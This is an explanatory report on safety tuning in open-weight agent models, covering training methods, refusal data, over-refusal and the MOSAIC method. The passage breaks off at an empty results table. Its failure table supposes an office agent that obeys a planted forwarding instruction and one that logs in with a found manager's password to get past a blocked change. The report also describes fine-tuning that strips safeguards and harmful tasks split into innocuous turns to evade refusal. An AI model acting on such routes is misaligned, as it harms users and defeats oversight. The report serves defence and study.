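# Safety tuning in open-weight language models that use tools, and what it guarantees

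## Open weights, agents and the stages of training

A large language model is a program that predicts how a text continues. Its predictions depend on its weights, or parameters, which are usually billions of numbers that training adjusts until the predictions fit the training examples. The developer of an open-weight model publishes these numbers, so anyone can download, run and change the model. Many companies run such models as agents, in a loop where the model calls a tool such as a mailbox or a calendar, reads the result and chooses the next step. Before release, developers usually put the model through safety tuning, a stage of training that should make it refuse harmful requests and avoid harmful actions. A company that builds an agent on downloaded weights has to know how far safety tuning still protects it when the model takes actions as well as generates text, and when someone has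 trained the model further.

### What a developer publishes

A model's weights are stored in large files. Ergo, which Amazon released on 1 December 2026, has 1.1 trillion parameters. TrustList's directory listing *Ergo* gives the download size as between 626 gigabytes and 2.22 terabytes, depending on how precisely the files store each number. Amazon offers the files on Hugging Face, the website where most developers share models, with a model card (a document that describes the model), a licence and a few lines of code that start the model. Anyone with the hardware can then run Ergo without any connection to Amazon.

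The developers of Claude and GPT keep the weights on their own servers, and customers send and receive text through an application programming interface (API). Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, reserves the term "open source" for models released with their training data and code, such as Pythia and OLMo, and places NVIDIA's Nemotron models between open-weight and open-source models because NVIDIA publishes much but not all of the data. Mozilla, in *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), checked sixteen notable open releases and found none with the data recipe that the standard definition of open source requires. Among agents, *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) comes closer, with public data, pipeline and models, but its training starts from Alibaba's Qwen3, which is only open-weight. An outsider can therefore read every example used to turn Qwen3 into an agent without knowing what Qwen3 had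 learned before.

For safety, downloadable models differ from those offered through an API mainly in how much control the developer keeps after release. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) compare two OpenAI releases in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. When outside testers found in April 2025 that an update of GPT-4o flattered users and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI restored the previous version. It cannot do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month, because nobody can recall the copies. Developers also cannot monitor how people use downloaded copies. At launch, OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) warned that determined attackers could fine-tune the models to bypass their refusals, and that the company could then neither add protections nor revoke access.

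The gpt-oss models date from August 2025, and several stronger families have appeared since. Lambert's timeline for 2026 lists Zhipu's GLM-5.2 in June, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 in July and GLM-5.3 in August; DeepSeek-V4 also came out that year. The leaders at the start of December are newer still. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) ranks Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot published on 4 November, first among all open-weight models and Ergo first among American ones. On the index Raschka uses, K3.1 Pro is level with the best public closed model of 93 days earlier, and Ergo with that of 177 days earlier. Amazon's announcement of Ergo (2026) also compares it with Mistral Large 4, Muse Spark Open, Nemotron 3 Ultra and Inkling 2 Small.

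How close these models come to the closed ones depends a good deal on the test. In Amazon's own runs of DeepSWE, a public programming benchmark, K3.1 Pro scores 77.9 and the closed Claude Opus 5.5 scores 71.3. On software tasks that Amazon keeps private, Opus 5.5 scores 85.3, Ergo 65.4 and K3.1 Pro 58.6. Either way, a company can use the open-weight models on real code and mailboxes.

### From pretraining to tool use

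Textbook accounts divide the training of such a model into four stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across trillions of tokens of text. It acquires most of its knowledge at this stage, including dangerous knowledge. The result is a base model, which continues text but does not reliably respond to requests. Given a question, it may produce a list of further questions. Instruction tuning fixes this by training the model on examples of requests and good replies, usually through supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce the replies.

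Next comes safety tuning, in which developers show the model harmful requests together with the refusals they want, or have it produce several answers and reinforce the better ones. A small amount of data and computing can be enough to change what a model refuses. *RUBAS* (June 2026), a method for making agents safer that was applied to two Qwen3 models, uses 2,353 training cases: 2,000 harmful, 235 sensitive and 118 benign. *Hardening Nemotron at the Model Layer* (2026), by the data company Scale AI, reports that training a Nemotron model to decline requests to profile people by religion or origin took 27 hours of processor time and cost about $186. Both examples add training to finished models, and a large developer may spend far more.

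The fourth stage teaches tool use with trajectories, which are full records of agent runs, including the reasoning, the tool calls and the results. The survey *AI Agent Systems* (2026) stresses that good training sets include corrected failures, so that the model learns to check its work and recover from mistakes as well as to act. Reinforcement learning often follows, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that led to good scores.

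Real pipelines follow this order only loosely. *INTELLECT-3* (2025) follows it fairly closely, with supervised training on chat and reasoning, a separate round on tool use, and then reinforcement learning. *Nanbeige4.2-3B* (2026) mixes the material instead. Agent data rises from 5.7% of the supervised training at the start to 68.9% by the end, and reinforcement learning on human preferences, on reasoning and on agent tasks comes afterwards. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes training separate expert models for fields such as mathematics, coding, agent work and instruction following, then training a single model to imitate them all.

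Training in tool use is also moving into the earliest stage, before a model has had any refusal training. At NVIDIA, Singhal, Jennings and colleagues (2026), in *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training*, add a "midtraining" stage of hundreds of billions of tokens between pretraining and the later stages. Its data are mostly software-engineering records, with a small share of agent runs. *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training* (2026) describes a base model with five pretraining stages, which include instructions in the second stage and trajectories from the third onward.

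The stages of training can also repeat. On its Kimi blog, Moonshot describes K3.1 Pro as Kimi K3 with another, much larger round of post-training, covering hundreds of kinds of task. Developers can do safety work at almost any point. Constantin (2026) reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Moonshot cut hacking data before it released the K3.1 Pro weights, while Scale AI did its safety tuning on models that NVIDIA had already built. A model described as safety-tuned may therefore have been trained further since. One experiment in *Beyond Task Completion* (2026), a study of agents that operate a computer, tests whether later training for skill wipes out safe behaviour that the model learned earlier.

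### One agent run and four ways it can fail

A language model can only write text, so it cannot open a mailbox itself. A surrounding program, often called a harness, recognises a tool call in the text, carries it out, adds the result to the record and runs the model again. Some models have a fixed format for this. The review *LLMs4All* (2025) explains that the gpt-oss format keeps reasoning, tool calls and final answers in separate channels.

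Suppose an employee asks an office assistant to find the email in which her colleague Priya proposed a budget meeting, and to put the meeting in the calendar. A short trajectory might run like this:

1. The model notes that it needs Priya's email first, and calls the mail tool with a search for "budget".
2. The harness runs the search and adds the email to the record. Priya suggests Tuesday or Wednesday afternoon.
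3. The model calls the calendar tool for both days. The result shows a clash on Tuesday and a free hour on Wednesday at three.
4. The model calls the calendar tool again to create the event and invite Priya. The harness returns a confirmation.
5. The model reports to the employee that the meeting is on Wednesday at three.

The invitation goes out at step 4, before the employee has read anything. Unless the company builds in a pause, nobody can catch a bad answer before it has consequences, as a person could in a chat. At step 2, Priya's email enters the same record as the employee's request, and the model has to work out from the text which of the two to obey. Neither feature is unusual. Amazon's demonstrations of Ergo include a run in which the model sorts a weekend's worth of customer support email from a single prompt, with no further human input.

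The same assistant can fail in four ways, which differ in who wants the harm.

| Failure | Who wants the harm | In the office |
|---|---|---|
| Carrying out a harmful request | The user | The employee wants to put pressure on a colleague and asks for her medical appointments. The assistant collects them from the shared calendar. |
| Being hijacked | An outsider who can get text in front of the agent | A message in the inbox contains a line that orders the assistant to forward all mail to an unknown address. The assistant forwards it. |
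| Acting carelessly on a legitimate request | Nobody | The assistant overlooks that Priya wrote from another time zone and books the wrong hour. |
| Harmful action that nobody asked for | Nobody | The calendar rejects a change. The assistant finds a manager's password in an old email and logs in with it. |

The careless booking and the borrowed password can be hard to tell apart in practice. In the booking case the assistant misses a fact, while in the password case it bypasses a restriction shown in the record to finish the job.

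Safety tuning traditionally teaches refusal, which suits only the request for the medical appointments, where the warning sign is in what the user asks. An assistant that meets a planted instruction should ignore it and keep working on the meeting, because refusing the whole task would be safe but useless. In the time zone case it should check or ask, and in the locked calendar case it should stop and report.

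Test results for one of these failures therefore reveal little about the others. Scale AI's work on Nemotron is an example, though the company is describing its own product. On a benchmark of 500 dangerous prompts, training cut one model's risk score from 25.8 to 15.3. A second Nemotron model went from ignoring 47% of planted instructions to ignoring 93%, but those instructions were meant only to make it waste tokens, a milder attack than stealing mail. The closest test to one for carelessness checked whether the first model pointed out a missing fact, which it did 86% of the time. None of the four risk areas Scale AI chose covers harm that nobody asked for.

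### Protections inside and outside the weights

A model-level safeguard is a protective behaviour trained into the weights, such as refusal. A system-level safeguard is outside the weights, such as a filter that screens messages, a mail tool with no forwarding function, or a rule that the employee must approve every invitation.

Downloaded weights usually come with only the model-level safeguards. OpenAI therefore called its gpt-oss document a model card, because other people would build the systems, and kept the términ "system card" for products that it runs itself, protections included. It warned that some of those systems would need extra safeguards to match what its API customers get. Microsoft and NVIDIA give companies the same advice in joint guidance, as Markovic (2026) reports in *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*. Open-weight models often arrive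 as bare files, and the company that runs them may have to supply the controls that a provider would otherwise handle. Scale AI gives the example of an analyst at a defence agency whose network has no outside connection, so no provider filters what passes between the analyst and the model.

Casper and colleagues think it is valuable for developers to publish a filter alongside the weights, but they add that anyone who holds the model can trivially switch it off. The filter therefore does nothing against a criminal who runs the model on his own machine. It can still help a company that runs an office assistant, because the company controls the harness and neither its employees nor the sender of a malicious email can remove the filter.

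Model-level safeguards come with the model file, but later changes to the model can weaken them. According to the Microsoft and NVIDIA guidance, fine-tuning, merging or compressing a model can have this effect while leaving its performance on ordinary tasks intact. A company that gets its copy from a third party may therefore have a capable assistant without the original safeguards, and would not notice this in daily use.

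### Three meanings of "guarantee"

People who call an agent safe may have any of three kinds of assurance in mind. The strictest is a proof that something holds in every case. No developer offers such a proof for a large model's behaviour under all possible inputs, and the outlook is worse for open weights because, according to Casper and colleagues, enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards. Near-certainty is possible for narrower facts. A cryptographic signature can confirm that a downloaded file matches the one the developer published. Microsoft and NVIDIA advise companies to check this before they test anything, since testing how a file behaves can't establish which file it is. Similarly, if the mail tool has no forwarding function, no model output can make that tool forward a message.

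The second kind is a measured rate. After Scale AI's training, Nemotron 3.5 Bolt declined 59% of 260 test requests to profile people. If those requests are a fair sample, the usual 95% margin is about six points either way, so the true rate could well be 53% or 65%. That margin covers only chance, not kinds of request that the test left out or a model run under other settings. A change of settings can matter more than chance. Scale AI's score of 15.3 for dangerous prompts applies when the model reasons before it answers. With reasoning switched off, the same trained weights score 38.1, which is worse than the 25.8 that the model scored with reasoning on before the training. *Beyond Task Completion* similarly warns that its combined score for skill and safety is for comparing models under one set-up and does not fully guarantee safety in use.

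Third, there is the contractual promise that the agent will or will not do something, or that one party will pay if it does. The licences that come with open weights are contracts too, but their conditions mostly bind the user. Kimi K3's licence, for instance, requires larger companies that sell access to the model to sign a separate agreement, and Lambert notes that courts have yet to test many such terms. A supplier can sign a promise about an agent without having measured anything. If the assistant then forwards the mailbox to a stranger, the customer may have a claim for damages, but damages would not undo the disclosure.

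## How the safety stage is trained

A language model gives every possible next token a probability, and the probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Safety tuning changes these probabilities so that, for example, when an employee asks the office assistant for a colleague's medical appointments, the model should be likely to refuse and unlikely to list them. The three usual methods are supervised training on example answers, preference training on pairs of answers, and reinforcement learning on answers that the model produces itself. Many developers use them in succession.

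In the formulas below, x is a prompt, y is an answer, and π(y|x) is the probability that the model being trained gives answer y to prompt x.

### Supervised training on example answers

As in instruction tuning, the model imitates one example answer to each prompt, usually a refusal if the prompt is harmful and a helpful reply if it is not. The answers can come from people, a stronger model or the model itself. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), a recipe for safety training in many languages, uses the model's own answers. The model replies three times to each harmful prompt and twice to each harmless one, and once more under an instruction that forces it to refuse. The data therefore contain a refusal even where the model would not have given one without that instruction.

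Training then measures how improbable the model finds the example answer. If the answer consists of the tokens t₁ to tₙ, the loss is

loss = −[ ln π(t₁|x) + ln π(t₂|x, t₁) + … + ln π(tₙ|x, t₁ … tₙ₋₁) ]

Suppose a refusal begins with "Sorry", and the model gives that token a probability of 0.05. The token adds −ln 0.05, or about 3.0, to the loss. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, and once the probability has risen to 0.9, the token adds only about 0.1. Since the probabilities of all possible first tokens sum to one, the combined probability of the others has fallen from 0.95 to 0.10.

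The trained model tends to refuse prompts that resemble the harmful ones in its training data. However, the loss does not measure harm. A token in the polite closing phrase counts as much as the token that determines whether the model refuses or complies, and the training data contains no answers marked as wrong.

### Preference training on pairs of answers

Preference training adds the wrong answer. The developer supplies a prompt with two answers and marks one as preferred and the other as rejected. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced a widely used way to train on such pairs, known as DPO. It keeps a frozen copy of the model as it was at the start, called the reference model. If π₀ stands for the reference model's probabilities, the change in any answer since the start is

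d(y) = ln [ π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ]

This log-ratio is zero before training, positive for an answer that has become more likely and negative for one that has become less likely. Writing y⁺ for the preferred answer and y⁻ for the rejected one, the DPO loss for one pair is

loss = −ln σ( β × [ d(y⁺) − d(y⁻) ] )

Here σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The constant β, which the developer sets, controls how close the model stays to the reference. Training minimises the average loss over all pairs.

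For example, a harmful prompt might have a refusal as the preferred answer and a compliant reply as the rejected one, with β set to 0.1. At the start both log-ratios are zero, so the loss is −ln σ(0) = −ln 0.5, or 0.693. Later, the refusal has a log-ratio of +2, so it is about 7.4 times as likely as before. The compliant reply has a log-ratio of −3, so it is about a twentieth as likely. Multiplying the difference of 5 by β gives a margin of 0.5. Since σ(0.5) is about 0.622, the loss is now about 0.474.

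The loss is still well above zero, although the harmful reply has become twenty times rarer. Training keeps pushing the two answers apart because the loss would reach zero only at an infinite margin, but the updates shrink as the model ranks the pair better. In the example, the factor that scales the updates drops from 0.5 to about 0.38.

The loss depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios. Values of −1 for the refusal and −6 for the compliant reply give the same loss as +2 and −3. The preferred refusal can therefore become less likely even as a falling loss makes training look successful, with the lost probability going to answers outside the pair.

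*Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) gives 0.1 as the usual default for β. Lower values let the model move further from the reference model. With β at 0.05, for example, a margin of 0.5 requires a difference of 10 between the log-ratios. Plaut's preferred and rejected "answers" are whole agent trajectories, so the same formula can apply to tool calls.

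A model can learn from the contrast between a better and a worse answer even when imitating the better one makes it perform worse. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) trained the third generation of its OLMo models. Ai2 started with a model that already reasoned well, averaging 70.3 on a set of benchmarks. When Ai2 trained it further to imitate answers from the larger Qwen3 32B, the average fell to 64.5. When Ai2 instead paired those same answers with worse ones from the much smaller Qwen3 0.6B and ran DPO, the average rose to 72.9. These benchmarks tested ability, not safety, but Ai2 used the same procedure to create the pairs in its safety data.

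### Reinforcement learning with a reward

In reinforcement learning, the developer supplies prompts and a way to score answers, and the model writes the answers. In the older form of the method, people first compare pairs of answers, and the developer trains a separate reward model to score the preferred answer higher. Developers usually assume that the probability of a person preferring one answer over another is σ(the difference between their rewards), where σ is the logistic function. Under this assumption, if the difference is 1, people prefer the higher-scoring answer about 73% of the time.

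The language model then trains to maximise

average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

The last term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities have drifted from those of the starting model. It equals the average of d(y) over answers that the model itself produces. In practice, developers subtract β × d(y) from the reward of each answer. For example, if β is 0.1 and an answer has become about 55 times as likely as at the start (a log-ratio of 4), its reward falls from 1.0 to 0.6.

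Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only for text similar to its training data, so a model that drifts too far from such text could get high scores for bad answers. The penalty also stops the model from settling on one high-scoring answer and repeating it. DPO uses the same objective, rearranged so that the log-ratios serve as the reward. The developer therefore needs neither a separate reward model nor newly generated answers during training.

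Many developers now use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in which the model writes several answers to each prompt and training compares each answer's score with the group's average. Suppose a guard model scores safe answers 1 and unsafe answers 0, and six of eight answers to a harmful prompt are safe. The average is 0.75, so each safe answer gets +0.25 and each unsafe one gets −0.75. Training then makes the safe answers more likely and the unsafe ones less likely.

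If all eight answers are safe, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from the prompt. A model that complies with a harmful request once in a thousand attempts will produce eight safe answers about 99% of the time, so this kind of training works well on common failures but rarely affects uncommon ones.

The term in the training objective that penalises drift from the starting model is also optional. Ettinger and colleagues left it out of Olmo 3's reinforcement learning, which they call common practice, and found that this neither destabilised training nor led the model to over-optimise its rewards. They still capped the size of each update.

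### Deliberative alignment and gpt-oss

A model trained by any of these methods has to work out the developer's rules from examples, much as an employee would who saw past decisions but never the handbook. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a way to teach the rules themselves to a model that reasons in text before it answers. It has four steps:

1. OpenAI trains a reasoning model to be helpful, with no safety data.
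2. For each test request, it puts the relevant part of its written safety policy in the prompt and has the model reason about the request and answer it. It then deletes the policy from the record. A reward model with access to the policy filters out poor examples.
3. It runs supervised training on the remaining prompts, reasoning and answers. Because the policy text is gone from the prompt, the model has to learn its content in order to reproduce the reasoning.
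4. In reinforcement learning, the same reward model scores new answers against the policy.

Earlier methods such as Constitutional AI also start from written principles, but they use the principles only to label or rank answers, then train the model on the results alone. OpenAI illustrates the difference with a request, written in a simple cipher, for a way to take payments that the police can't trace. The model decodes the message, identifies an attempt to get around its rules, recalls the policy on helping with crime and refuses.

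OpenAI used the method to train gpt-oss to refuse prohibited requests, resist jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's refusals) and follow an order of precedence among instructions. The models followed that order less well than OpenAI's closed model o4-mini. OpenAI had also filtered hazardous material, especially on biological weapons, out of the pretraining data. The model card gives neither the amount of safety data nor the text of the policy, so a company that downloads gpt-oss does not get a copy of the rules the models were trained to follow.

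OpenAI also chose to put no direct training pressure on the content of gpt-oss's reasoning. It feared that a model penalised for bad reasoning would learn to hide it, and it wanted developers to be able to monitor the reasoning for misbehaviour. Deliberative alignment does train on reasoning in its supervised step, so the choice presumably concerns reinforcement learning. As a result, the reasoning can contain material that breaks OpenAI's policy, and the company advises developers to filter or summarise it before showing it to users.

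The model card reports two tests of disallowed content. On the older and easier set, gpt-oss-120b scored between 0.967 and 1.000 in every category, and OpenAI planned to stop publishing this test because nearly all its recent models get top scores. The newer set uses longer conversations that resemble real use. The scores below cover some of its eleven categories and show the share of replies that an automated grader did not judge unsafe.

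| Category | gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-20b | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illicit advice, non-violent | 0.692 | 0.656 | 0.658 |
| Illicit advice, violent | 0.817 | 0.744 | 0.845 |
| Threatening harassment | 0.832 | 0.819 | 0.695 |
| Personal data | 0.888 | 0.921 | 0.847 |
| Instructions for self-harm | 0.910 | 0.899 | 0.901 |
| Sexual content about minors | 0.967 | 0.866 | 0.862 |

The larger gpt-oss model scored above o4-mini in nine of the eleven categories, so open weights did not mean weaker chat safety at release. But the grader still judged about three in ten of the model's replies unsafe in the category of non-violent illicit advice. OpenAI built the test set to be hard, so that figure does not estimate how often the model fails in ordinary use.

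gpt-oss-120b scored between 0.979 and 0.993 on jailbreaks, higher than on most of the plain conversations in the table. This is probably because the jailbreak test adds known tricks to requests from the easier set, which the model already refuses well. The model did worse on long conversations that drift towards something illicit without any trick.

Other developers can copy the method with open models. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, had larger reasoning models write policy-based reasoning on 41,000 prompts, trained six smaller models on it, and then ran GRPO with a guard model as the scorer. A safer teacher did not reliably produce a safer student. A weak teacher could also reduce general ability, as when the 14-billion-parameter student lost about half its score on general tests after learning from a 1.5-billion-parameter teacher.

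### What the safety data look like

Few developers publish their safety data. Ai2 does so for Olmo 3 and the earlier Tülu 3, which was built on Meta's Llama 3.1 base models (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, *Tülu 3*, 2024). Both projects mix safety examples with mathematics, code and chat in the same training runs, rather than having a separate safety stage.

| Training run | Safety prompts | All prompts | Share |
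|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3, supervised | 110,983 | 939,344 | 11.8% |
| Olmo 3 Instruct, supervised | 110,295 | 2,152,112 | 5.1% |
| Olmo 3 Instruct, DPO | 26,671 | 259,922 | 10.3% |
| Olmo 3 Instruct, reinforcement learning | no safety set | 171,950 | – |
| Olmo 3 Think 7B, supervised | 89,642 | 2,268,468 | 4.0% |
| Olmo 3 Think 7B, DPO | 11,881 | 200,000 | 5.9% |
| Olmo 3 Think 7B, reinforcement learning | no safety set | 104,869 | – |

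Olmo 3 Instruct answers directly, while Olmo 3 Think reasons first. From Tülu 3 to Olmo 3 Instruct, the number of safety prompts in supervised training hardly changed, but their share fell by more than half because the rest of the training data grew.

The prompts come from three public collections. CoCoNot contains requests that a model should not comply with, including some that are out of scope rather than dangerous. WildJailbreak and WildGuardMix contain plain harmful requests, harmful requests wrapped in a jailbreak, and harmless counterparts of both. *WildGuard* (2024) reports that the training split of WildGuardMix has 86,759 items, drawn from synthetic prompts, real conversations and examples written by human annotators. The dataset was meant mainly to train a guard model, so it includes both refusals and compliant answers.

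The replies in safety training data often come from other companies' models. For Olmo 3 Think, Ettinger and colleagues reused the Tülu 3 safety prompts and had DeepSeek R1 write new reasoning and replies. Their preference pairs for the same model treat Qwen3 32B's reply as the preferred one and Qwen3 0.6B's as the rejected one, even when the smaller model's reply to a harmful prompt is safer. An open-weight model can therefore learn another developer's standards for what to refuse.

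Later training for skill can lower or raise a model's safety score by a few points. For the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3, Lambert and colleagues report an average score on six safety tests of 93.1 after supervised training, 87.2 after DPO and 85.5 after reinforcement learning, which rewarded only correct mathematics and precisely followed instructions. Meanwhile, the average across all skills rose from 60.6 to 65.1. The three safety scores are 89.5, 89.9 and 87.6 for the smaller Olmo 3 Instruct, and 65.8, 67.7 and 70.7 for the smaller Olmo 3 Think. Ai2 chose the final version of Olmo 3 Instruct mainly by its average over many tests, so a small loss of safety need not stop a release.

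These figures may also make Tülu 3 look safer than it is. Its developers held back some tests until the end to check whether they had tuned the model too closely to the others, but none of the held-back tests measured safety. They did remove training prompts that overlapped with the safety tests.

Safety data can weaken a model's other skills. When Ai2 added safety examples to a small trial mix for the instruction model, its score fell from 23.2 to 14.0 on a coding test and from 61.7 to 56.0 on following precise instructions. In a similar trial for the reasoning model, the average over all tests rose slightly, from 39.2 to 40.9, so the effect depends on what else is in the mix.

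Nearly all of this training data is conversation. Olmo 3 Instruct was also trained on 227,579 tool-use prompts, but the refusals Ettinger and colleagues describe in that data occur because information or tools are missing.

### Over-refusal

Over-refusal means refusing harmless requests, usually because they look like harmful ones. An office assistant might decline to explain how to kill a frozen process on a laptop because of the word "kill", or refuse to summarise a report on workplace harassment. A test that only counts unsafe replies doesn't measure over-refusal, so a model that refuses everything would get a perfect score.

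Unbalanced training data are one cause of excessive refusal. *How I Aligned Your Model* warns that if safety data pair short task requests almost only with refusals, a model can learn to refuse requests because they are short. OpenAI gives a more general cause: models that learn only from labelled examples have to guess the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable requests, and they guess badly near it. *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes* (2026), which adds example cases to the written rules of deliberative alignment, also lists excessive refusal, along with jailbreaks, as a remaining weakness of the standard methods.

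The main remedy for needless refusals is to train on borderline but harmless prompts. Supervised training pairs these prompts with helpful answers. DPO treats the helpful answer as preferred and the refusal as rejected, the reverse of what it does for a harmful prompt. In reinforcement learning, the scorer has to give needless refusals a lower score, which a guard model that checks only for harm will not do.

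WildJailbreak contains many such prompts, including harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024), which introduced the collection, reports results for an older 7-billion-parameter model trained on all of it. On test prompts from the same collection, harmful requests succeeded 1.7% of the time and the model refused 1.6% of the harmless ones, so a model can evidently keep both rates low at once. The test prompts resembled the training data, though, and the model refused only 86.8% of a different set of jailbreaks.

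The importance of the two error rates also depends on how common each kind of request is. If five of every thousand requests to an office assistant are harmful, a model that wrongly refuses 2% of the harmless requests will turn away about twenty of them, four times the number of harmful requests. This gives a company a strong incentive to make the model refuse less often.

OpenAI found that its o1 model, trained with deliberative alignment, had better combined results on jailbreaks and XSTest, a test for over-refusal, than GPT-4o and other leading models of 2024. The gpt-oss model card has no section on over-refusal, so its scores for disallowed content cannot show how much of the models' safety comes from distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones and how much comes from general caution.

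### Lower probabilities, but no forbidden outputs

All these methods shift probabilities, and none of them forbids an output. For reinforcement learning with a drift penalty, and for DPO, which shares its objective, this follows from the mathematics. Rafailov and colleagues give the best possible solution as

π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) × exp( r(x,y)/β ) / Z(x)

where π* is the ideal trained model, r is the reward and Z(x) is a scaling factor that makes the probabilities add up to one. Training multiplies the old probability of each answer by a positive number. However low the reward, the number is never zero, so any answer that was possible before remains possible.

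Suppose a model refuses a certain harmful request 90% of the time and complies 10% of the time, and that refusing earns a reward of 1 and complying earns 0. With β at 0.5, perfect training reduces compliance to about 1.5%. With β at 0.1, it reduces compliance to about one in 200,000. These ideal results apply to prompts in the training data, and the formula doesn't guarantee them for a prompt unlike any of those. Leaving out the penalty, as Ai2 did, doesn't make compliance impossible either, because language models compute token probabilities with a function that never returns exactly zero. The software that runs a model can cut off very unlikely tokens, but that setting is not part of the weights and affects rare tokens whether or not they are harmful.

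Pathmanathan and Huang observed this leftover probability when they sampled eight answers to each harmful prompt from their trained models. For many of the prompts on which a model had failed at the first attempt, more than half of the eight answers were safe. The unsafe answers were also closer than the safe ones to what the model would have produced before this training, which suggests that the old behaviour survived the training.

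Pathmanathan and Huang used this to choose, from eight answers, the one whose internal representation was least like the original model's. On three benchmarks, this lowered attack success by 28% to 35% on average but somewhat reduced general ability. The method still helped after reinforcement learning.

A single refusal is weak evidence that a model will always refuse a request. If a model complies with a request 1% of the time and each attempt is independent, someone who tries a hundred times has a 63% chance of at least one success. Two models with the same safety training can also fail on different prompts. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) found in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* that the jailbreaks that work on a model depend heavily on its individual pretraining run, even when the pretraining data are the same.

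## Training a model to judge actions and ignore planted instructions

Most of the safety data described so far teach a model to begin its reply to a harmful request with a refusal. An agent has to decide again at every step whether to refuse, and after a few steps it is reading mostly tool calls and their results. Chat data contain little text of that kind, so they give the model few examples of when to stop partway through a task.

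### Harm that the first request does not show

An employee might ask the office assistant, in three separate messages, for a list of people who were absent in March, for the notes in one colleague's calendar, and for an email to the whole team that combines the two. Each request could be routine, but together they reveal the colleague's medical history to the team. *Unsafer in Many Turns* (2026) tests agents with sequences like this. It splits 365 harmful tasks for tools such as a file system, a browser and a database into harmless-looking turns, and reports that agents were substantially less safe on the split tasks. In one example, agents reject a command to erase every file on a machine but carry out the deletion when it comes as three innocuous instructions.

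In other cases the harm appears only in a tool's result. Suppose the employee asks the assistant to clear out a folder of old drafts. The request gives no reason to refuse, but the file list shows that the folder also holds the only signed copy of a contract. The assistant should stop before calling the delete function, but if every refusal in its training data comes at the start of a reply, it has no example of stopping at this point. Planted instructions also arrive in the results of the model's own tool calls.

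Training that scores only the final answer can miss harmful actions, because an agent can email private medical notes and then finish with a polite summary. In *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026), Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues at Microsoft Research make this criticism of methods designed for conversation. They ran GPT-4o and GPT-5 as ordinary tool-calling agents on AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks such as fraud and harassment, and recorded no refusals from either model. Their way of counting refusals may partly explain this, since the agents had no refusal tool and GPT-5 scored only 0.11 for harm on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-4o scored 0.31.

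### How MOSAIC trains an agent to stop

MOSAIC, the method that Agarwal and colleagues propose, changes both the format of an agent's steps and the reward it trains on. At each step the model goes through a short loop:

1. It writes a plan for what to do next.
2. If it chooses to, it opens a separate block of safety reasoning about the planned action. This covers possible harm, sensitive data, changes to permissions and whether anyone could undo the action.
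3. It calls a tool, gives its final answer, or calls a special refusal tool, which ends the run and records a reason.

The check is optional, so the assistant can skip it when looking up a free hour and use it before sending a file outside the company. The model starts a check by generating the marker that opens the block, so training can influence how often it checks.

When refusal is a tool, the model can choose it at every step of the run, just as it can choose a mail or calendar call. The harness can recognise a refusal without interpreting prose, and the company gets a record of why the agent stopped. The reward also trains the model's decision to refuse, whereas a filter added after the model has written its output would leave the model's choices unchanged.

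The training tasks come from Agent-SafetyBench, a collection of about 2,000 tasks in 349 simulated environments. Some are harmful, some are benign, and some can be done either safely or unsafely. The model attempts each task four times. A judge, which is GPT-4o in the main experiments, then reads two complete trajectories at a time, including the reasoning and tool calls, and chooses the safer and more appropriate one or declares a tie. A win earns one point and a tie half a point. Four trajectories make six pairs, so each trajectory ends up with between 0 and 3 points. The full reward is

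reward = comparison points + format score − length penalty

The format score adds at most 2 points for output that the harness can parse. The length penalty starts when a turn exceeds 400 tokens and subtracts half a point at 600 tokens. GRPO compares each trajectory's reward with the average of its group. The updates exclude the text of tool results because the model did not write it.

Agarwal and colleagues give an example in which a user asks for recent research on sound therapy. One trajectory finds a research paper among the available files and summarises it, which earns 2.5 points. Another refuses because the question touches on medicine and gets 2. The other two answer from general knowledge without looking at any file and get 1 and 0.5. The average is 1.5, so if the format and length terms are equal, training encourages the first two trajectories and discourages the other two.

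A judge that scored each trajectory separately would need a written standard of acceptable behaviour that covers therapy questions, bank transfers and file deletions. In practice such a judge gives a coarse label. The one Agarwal and colleagues tested could answer only "appropriate" or "inappropriate", and it might well have given all four trajectories in the example the same label, leaving GRPO with no training signal. Comparing pairs still produces a ranking in such cases, and the judge only has to pick the better of two concrete runs.

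The ranking can still be wrong. The question about sound therapy was harmless, and the judge had been instructed to prefer help over refusal in borderline cases, yet it ranked the refusal second. The judge also chose whichever trajectory it read first in about 60% of comparisons. Agarwal and colleagues randomised the order, which turns this bias into noise. During training, ties rose from about half of all comparisons to three quarters, so the model learned less from later steps.

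### What MOSAIC changed in each model

Agarwal and colleagues trained four open-weight models and tested them on tasks and tools absent from the training data. AgentHarm pairs each harmful task with a benign one of similar difficulty, which lets researchers count needless refusals. Agent Security Bench measures how often an agent follows instructions planted in tool results, and how often it finishes benign tasks when there is no attack. Each cell below gives the figures before and after training.

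| Model | Harmful tasks refused | Benign tasks refused | Hijacking succeeded | Benign tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
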